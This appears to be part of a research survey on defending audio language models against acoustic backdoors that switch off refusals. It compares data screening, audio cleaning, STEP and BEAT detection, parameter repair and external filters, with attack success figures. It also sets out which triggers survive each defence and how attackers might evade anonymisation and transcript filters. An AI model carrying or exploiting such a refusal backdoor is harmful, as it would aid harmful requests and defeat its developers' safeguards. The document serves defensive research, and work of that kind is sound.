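No published defence has stopped every acoustic trigger that switches off refusals. Lin and colleagues tried two defences on their backdoored models. Removing non-speech sound almost eliminated the noise trigger but left the speed and emotion triggers largely effective. Mixing in parameters from a clean model removed the emotion trigger from two models and ruined the third model. Most other tests of defences involve classifiers, speech recognisers or text models. A separate filter that checks the request or the answer may be the better safeguard, because the trigger affects only the model's own refusal.

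### Screening the training data

A developer can search outside data for poisoned examples before training on it. The trigger is hard to find without knowing which sound to listen for, but the payload of a refusal backdoor is visible in the text. Every poisoned example in AudioSafe pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer, so a program could find these pairs from the transcripts and answers alone.

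If the program found 90 of 100 poisoned examples, the remaining ten might be too few for a working backdoor. The 90 it found could also help the developer identify the trigger. If almost all of them were spoken faster than the refused requests, the developer could record more harmful requests at that pace and pair them with refusals.

Screening training data by content fails when the poisoned examples look harmless, like the number lists that taught a model to answer in German. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a method that removes words with an unusually strong link to a particular label, but it works only for classifiers. Fortier and colleagues isolated their poisoned recordings by clustering the encoder's vectors, but only after choosing the number of clusters with hindsight. An average loss curve reveals little about poisoning. None of these methods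 helps someone who downloads a finished model.

### Cleaning the recording

A voice activity detector identifies which short stretches of a recording contain speech, so that software can cut out the rest. Lin and colleagues applied an open detector, Silero-VAD, to recordings with the trigger. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Average without defence | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average with defence |
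|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 55.0% | 95.0% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% | 35.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 76.3% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 3.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 15.0% | 42.2% | 68.0% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The defence's effect on the speed and emotion triggers varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. It roughly halved the success of the speed trigger on Qwen2-Audio but hardly affected the other two models. Pauses are part of how hurried or upset speech sounds, so cutting them may have removed some of what Qwen2-Audio had learned to recognise. The average clean refusal rate stayed above 97% for every trigger except volume, where it fell from 89.6% to 74.7%.

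The defence worked surprisingly well against noise. A voice activity detector normally marks when someone is speaking and does not separate the voice from background noise such as traffic, so some noise should have remained under the words. Perhaps the models relied on the noise in the pauses, or perhaps the researchers' software also reduced noise during speech. If the models relied on the pauses, the defence might not stop a noise that occurs only while someone is talking. The method should work more reliably against the car horns and finger snaps used by Bartolini and colleagues, which came before or after the speech. Krčo and colleagues cite that study as evidence that voice activity detection can mitigate such an attack.

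To remove a sound that overlaps with speech, Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, use a mask. They divide the recording into small cells, each covering a short time and a narrow range of frequencies. With X as the speech and N as the trigger, the ideal mask for a cell is

M(t, f) = 1 if |X(t, f)|² > |N(t, f)|², and 0 otherwise

A neural network learns to predict a mask from a recording that mixes speech with other sounds. Multiplying the recording's spectrogram by the mask keeps the time-frequency cells where speech is stronger and silences the others. Xin and Lv report that this masking weakens backdoor triggers in speech command classifiers while preserving some accuracy.

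The method assumes that the trigger mostly occupies different spectrogram cells from the speech, as a high-pitched tone would. If the trigger is faster speech or an angry voice, there is no separate signal to remove. Training also requires a clean copy of each poisoned recording to calculate the correct masks. A defender who has only intercepted suspicious recordings would not have those copies.

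Deleting parts of the recording works badly when the defender doesn't know where the trigger is. Yun and colleagues tried this on their backdoored speech encoder, which fails to transcribe speech when a siren is present. Removing 40% of the frames raised the word error rate on clean speech from 11.4% to 83.2%, while the rate on speech with the siren stayed above 98%.

Voice anonymisation, which changes the speaker's voice, can weaken backdoors triggered by a particular voice. Krčo and colleagues tested it on backdoors triggered by the voices of Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. One method alters the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps its rhythm and intonation. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, it reduced the attack success rate from 41.8% to 9.6% for Patel and from 50.9% to 12.9% for Watts. Another method, which generates a new recording in a different voice, reduced both rates to below 1%.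 However, an attacker who anticipates anonymisation can largely restore the backdoor.

A more drastic option is to transcribe each request with a trusted recogniser and have a standard synthetic voice read it to the model. This should remove the speaker's pace, emotion, accent and identity. But it would also remove the tone of voice that direct audio input is supposed to preserve, so the developer might as well use a cascaded system.

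### Testing whether the output is too stable or too fragile

Another approach leaves the recording alone and tries to recognise that it contains a trigger. An older method called STRIP mixes the input with other recordings and watches the model's prediction. Ordinary speech becomes confusing when another voice covers it, so the prediction should change or become uncertain. A strong trigger may keep producing the attacker's label. STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy:

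H = −Σᵢ yᵢ · log₂(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the probability of label i. With two labels, a 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99:1 prediction about 0.08. STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy stays unusually low. Xin and Lv adapted it to speech by giving every added disturbance the same signal-to-noise ratio, so that loud and quiet recordings undergo an equally hard test.

This works for triggers that dominate the prediction, but some triggers are fragile. For example, a trigger made of one room's echo may stop working when software adds another room's echo. *STEP*, published by Wang and colleagues in March 2026, therefore looks for two signs of a trigger.

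One detection method runs two tests on a recording. In the first, it mixes the recording with other speech at three strengths, five times each, and counts how often the model's label changes. Unusually few changes are suspicious. In the second, it applies 11 milder distortions, such as noise, echo, filtering and small changes of speed. These should not affect the label of ordinary speech, so unusually many changes are suspicious. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score the two patterns, and the method uses a weighted average of the scores to decide whether to flag the recording.

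Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of trigger on a model that identifies speakers. STEP had an average AUROC of 97.92%, compared with 90.39% for STRIP. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with a trigger gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The next table gives the AUROC for three of the triggers and shows why STEP needs both tests.

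| Test | Sine tone | Emotional voice | Room echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing only | 99.84% | 56.61% | 58.13% |
| Distortion only | 89.52% | 94.37% | 94.04% |
| Both | 99.97% | 97.65% | 95.67% |

Mixing alone was little better than guessing for emotion and echo. STEP also detected every successful attack in a test with sounds played in a meeting room and recorded on three phones. With other classifiers trained to recognise spoken commands, its average AUROC fell to about 92%. All the main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, four times the rate Lin and colleagues used. A backdoor learned from fewer examples might respond differently.

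A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. At the threshold where STEP's false-alarm rate equals its miss rate, both average 4.54%. If one of 10,000 requests were an attack, STEP would flag about 454 harmless recordings and probably the attack. A service could run further checks on the flagged recordings but could hardly block them all.

Wang and colleagues also found that a detector called SCALE-UP, which makes the input louder and checks whether the prediction changes, did no better than guessing. They attribute this to speech models adjusting every recording to the same volume before processing it. On a system without this step, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%. This makes it more plausible that similar preprocessing erased Lin and colleagues' volume trigger, which would explain why it failed.

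### Could "refuse or comply" serve as the label?

STEP needs only a label for each input, but an audio language model produces free text. A second program could label each answer "refuse" or "comply", though the two tests would not be equally useful.

Mixing would probably reveal little in a language model. The speaker classifier had 251 possible answers, so it was unusual for an answer to survive heavy mixing, but a language model normally complies with requests. It answers a harmless question about the weather before and after mixing, and it may do the same with a harmful request that contains a trigger.

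Mildly distorting the recording is a more promising way to detect a backdoor. The model should still answer a question about the weather when the recording is slightly slower. If a harmful request succeeded only because of its fast pace, the model should refuse it once software slows it down enough. A change from compliance to refusal would therefore be a warning sign, whereas STEP counts changes in either direction.

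Distorting a recording would expose a trigger only if the distortion broke it, and it is difficult to choose the right distortion when nobody knows what the trigger is. For example, slowing a recording by 20% undoes a 25% increase in speed, but adding noise would not make an angry voice calm. Krčo and colleagues' voice trigger kept most of its effect under added noise and moderate echo, so neither distortion would often expose it.

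Over-refusal would also cause false alarms. If each of 11 distorted versions of a harmless request independently had a 2% chance of being refused, the system would flag about one harmless request in five. In practice, the refusals would tend to occur together, which would lower the rate. Wang and colleagues did not test language models. They leave transcription and attackers who try to evade STEP to future work.

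### Probing with a request the model should refuse

For text models, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, found a way to use refusals directly. Their method, BEAT, keeps a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and joins it to each incoming message. If the message contains no trigger, the model still refuses. If it does contain one, the model often answers the probe as well. BEAT flags a message x when

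D(M(p), M(p + x)) > ε

where M(p) is the model's set of answers to the probe alone, M(p + x) its answers to the probe joined to the message, D the distance between the two sets, and ε a threshold.

To estimate D, BEAT samples ten answers in each case, keeps roughly the first ten words of each and converts them into vectors that represent their meaning. It then pairs answers from the two sets to minimize the total distance within pairs. Refusals closely match other refusals, but compliant answers have no close match among them. Keeping more words made detection worse, because models usually refuse in the first few words and the explanations that follow vary.

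Many older detectors fail on backdoors that suppress refusals because each harmful request gets a different answer, leaving no fixed output to look for. This approach avoids that problem because refusals are much more alike.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five models whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback. The average AUROC was 99.6%. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, BEAT detected every triggered request in these tests. BEAT still worked when they reduced the number of poisoned training examples from 50 to 10, although the backdoor became less effective.

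Detection was hardest when the trigger was a sentence structure rather than particular words. Joining the probe to the message can disturb this structure, and the AUROC fell to 93.7%. Using three probes raised it to 96.5%.

An audio version of BEAT could face the same difficulty, because pace and emotion normally extend over the whole recording. If the service joined a calmly spoken probe to a fast request, only part of the recording would be fast, and the trigger might not work. If the trigger still worked, BEAT would also flag fast talkers with harmless requests, because it responds to the trigger regardless of what the user wants.

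That would be a nuisance in daily use but helpful in an audit before release. An auditor could read the same probes in many voices, emotions, speeds and acoustic settings, and look for a condition in which refusals stop. A few probes per condition would reveal a backdoor as strong as the speed trigger. Choosing the conditions is harder, especially if the trigger is a sequence of sounds.

### Repairing the model

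A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by changing the model's parameters. Lin and colleagues tested Fine-Mixing, which replaces some of the tampered model's parameters with those of a clean model and then usually fine-tunes the mixed model on clean data. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after the repair, followed by the clean refusal rate.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
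|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65.0% / 100% | 23.0% / 13.2% | 94.2% / 91.7% |
| Emotion | 0% / 100% | 4.8% / 0.1% | 0% / 100% |
| Noise | 0% / 100% | 0% / 1.7% | 92.8% / 92.6% |
| Accent | 9.6% / 100% | 12.2% / 1.1% | 79.6% / 100% |
| Volume | 0% / 86.5% | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 94.4% |

Qwen2.5-Omni had largely stopped giving sensible answers, so its low attack success rates do not show that the repair worked. Lin and colleagues write that its clean refusal rate fell below 15% for all triggers, but their table gives 22.0% for volume. Without this model, the average attack success rate is 79.6% for speed, 46.4% for noise, 44.6% for accent and 0% for emotion.

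Removal appears to succeed for the emotion trigger in the other two models and for the noise trigger in Qwen2-Audio. But a model that refused every request would get the same scores, and the main text again reports no test with harmless requests.

The toy model of safety training helps explain why mixing may fail. Its general tendency to comply with harmful requests was b = −5, and the trigger added w = 10. If mixing with a clean model halves w to 5, b + w is 0 and the model complies with half of the triggered requests. If w had been 20, halving it would leave b + w at 5, and the model would still comply 99.3% of the time. Mixing can therefore remove a weak backdoor and leave a strong one almost intact. But unless speed had the larger w, this does not explain why the emotion backdoor disappeared and the speed backdoor survived when both had worked every time.

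Fine-Mixing also worked unevenly in text models. Kim and Lee planted backdoors that made models give rude answers. In Llama 2, Fine-Mixing reduced the attack success rate from 83.5% to 10.1% when the trigger was a rare token, but only from 96.3% to 80.3% when it was a sentence structure. Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples without mixing lowered these rates only to 80.3% and 94.5%.

In Kim and Lee's own method, the developer adds four artificial triggers to the training data, each linked to a string of random words. The developer hopes the model will represent these triggers much like the attacker's unknown one. Further training then teaches the model to answer normally when the artificial triggers are present, which should weaken the attacker's trigger as well. In the tests with rude answers on Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B, attack success fell to 0.9% or less. But Qwen3-8B then handled only 77% to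 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. It is uncertain whether a model would represent an artificial beep and an angry voice similarly enough for the method to work on audio.

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech had mixed results against the speaker backdoors of Krčo and colleagues. The table shows the attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

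| Model and target | Before | After parliamentary speeches | After celebrity recordings without the target | After celebrity recordings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Almost any clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the parliamentary speeches only lowered the average from about 46% to 32%. With just two targets, Krčo and colleagues cannot explain the difference between Patel and Watts. Adding recordings of the target's own voice with correct transcripts removed the backdoor completely in both models. This fits the toy model's prediction that correctly labelled examples containing the trigger weaken a backdoor most.

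Yun and colleagues tried two ways to repair their backdoored encoder. They first pruned it, removing the internal units that responded most to the siren trigger while trying to keep those that mattered for clean speech. At a pruning rate of 60%, the word error rate with the siren fell from 98.4% to 37.3%, but without the siren it rose from 11.4% to 23.4%. Retraining the whole speech recogniser on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech worked better, bringing the error rate with the siren below 20%. This took about 12.8 times the usual amount of training, and few tasks other than transcription have that much labelled data.

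Clean preference training nearly eliminated the refusal backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues studied in text models. It seems an obvious method to try on acoustic backdoors, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Filters outside the model

An acoustic trigger defeats only the model's own refusal and leaves the wording of the request unchanged, so a filter applied to a transcript from an independent speech recogniser could still block the request. A second filter could check the answer before the user hears it. Neither requires the developer to know the trigger or even that a backdoor exists. OpenAI already uses checks of this kind with its voice models.

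Krčo and colleagues point out that inspecting transcripts cannot directly identify a trigger in the speaker's voice. This matters less for a refusal backdoor, because the harmful words still appear in the transcript. But the transcript has to come from a speech recogniser the attacker has not tampered with. Krčo and colleagues showed experimentally that a tampered recogniser can rewrite what the user said, which could hide a harmful request from a filter that reads the transcript.

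If the filters make independent mistakes, the share of triggered requests that lead to a harmful answer is

A · (1 − f_in) · (1 − f_out)

where A is the attack success rate, and f_in and f_out are the shares of harmful requests and harmful answers that the two filters catch. If the answer filter misses 3.0% of harmful answers, as Llama Guard 3 did in Roh and colleagues' check, and the request filter catches 80% of harmful requests, a backdoor that always works would succeed in 0.6% of attempts. The real share could be higher, since vague wording might get past both filters.

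Filters can also miss harmful requests and actions. A transcript does not show that the person asking how to change a light bulb is a small child. A filter on answers won't detect a backdoor that uploads a password and then replies normally. In a live conversation, the model may have spoken part of a harmful answer before the filter interrupts it. None of the backdoor studies discussed here measured how many triggered requests such filters would stop.

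The last table shows the results of each defence against the three families of triggers. A cell is blank where there is no test on audio. Arrows go from the result without the defence to the result with it. The figures are attack success rates unless labelled otherwise, so they are not directly comparable between rows.

| Defence | Added sound | Change to the whole recording | Property of the speech |
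|---|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detection (Lin and colleagues) | Noise: 88.7% → 1.3% | Speed: 100% → 83.3% | Emotion: 100% → 76.3%; accent: 51.1% → 41.7% |
| Spectrogram mask (Xin and Lv) | Weakened the trigger in command classifiers | | |
| Deleting 40% of frames (Yun and colleagues) | Siren, word error rate: 98.1% → 99.7% | | |
| Voice anonymisation, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (Krčo and colleagues) | | | Speaker's voice: 46% → 11% or less |
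| STEP (Wang and colleagues) | AUROC 99.85% to 100% | AUROC 94.96% to 97.34% | Emotion: AUROC 97.65% |
| BEAT (Yi and colleagues) | | | |
| Fine-Mixing, without Qwen2.5-Omni (Lin and colleagues) | Noise: 84.0% → 46.4% | Speed: 100% → 79.6% | Emotion: 100% → 0%; accent: 56.3% → 44.6% |
| Artificial triggers (Kim and Lee) | | | |
| Fine-tuning on parliamentary speeches, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (Krčo and colleagues) | | | Speaker's voice: 46% → 32% |
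| Pruning at 60% (Yun and colleagues) | Siren, word error rate: 98.4% → 37.3% | | |
| Retraining on at least 80 hours of speech (Yun and colleagues) | Siren, word error rate: 98.4% → below 20% | | |
| Filters on the transcript or answer | | | |
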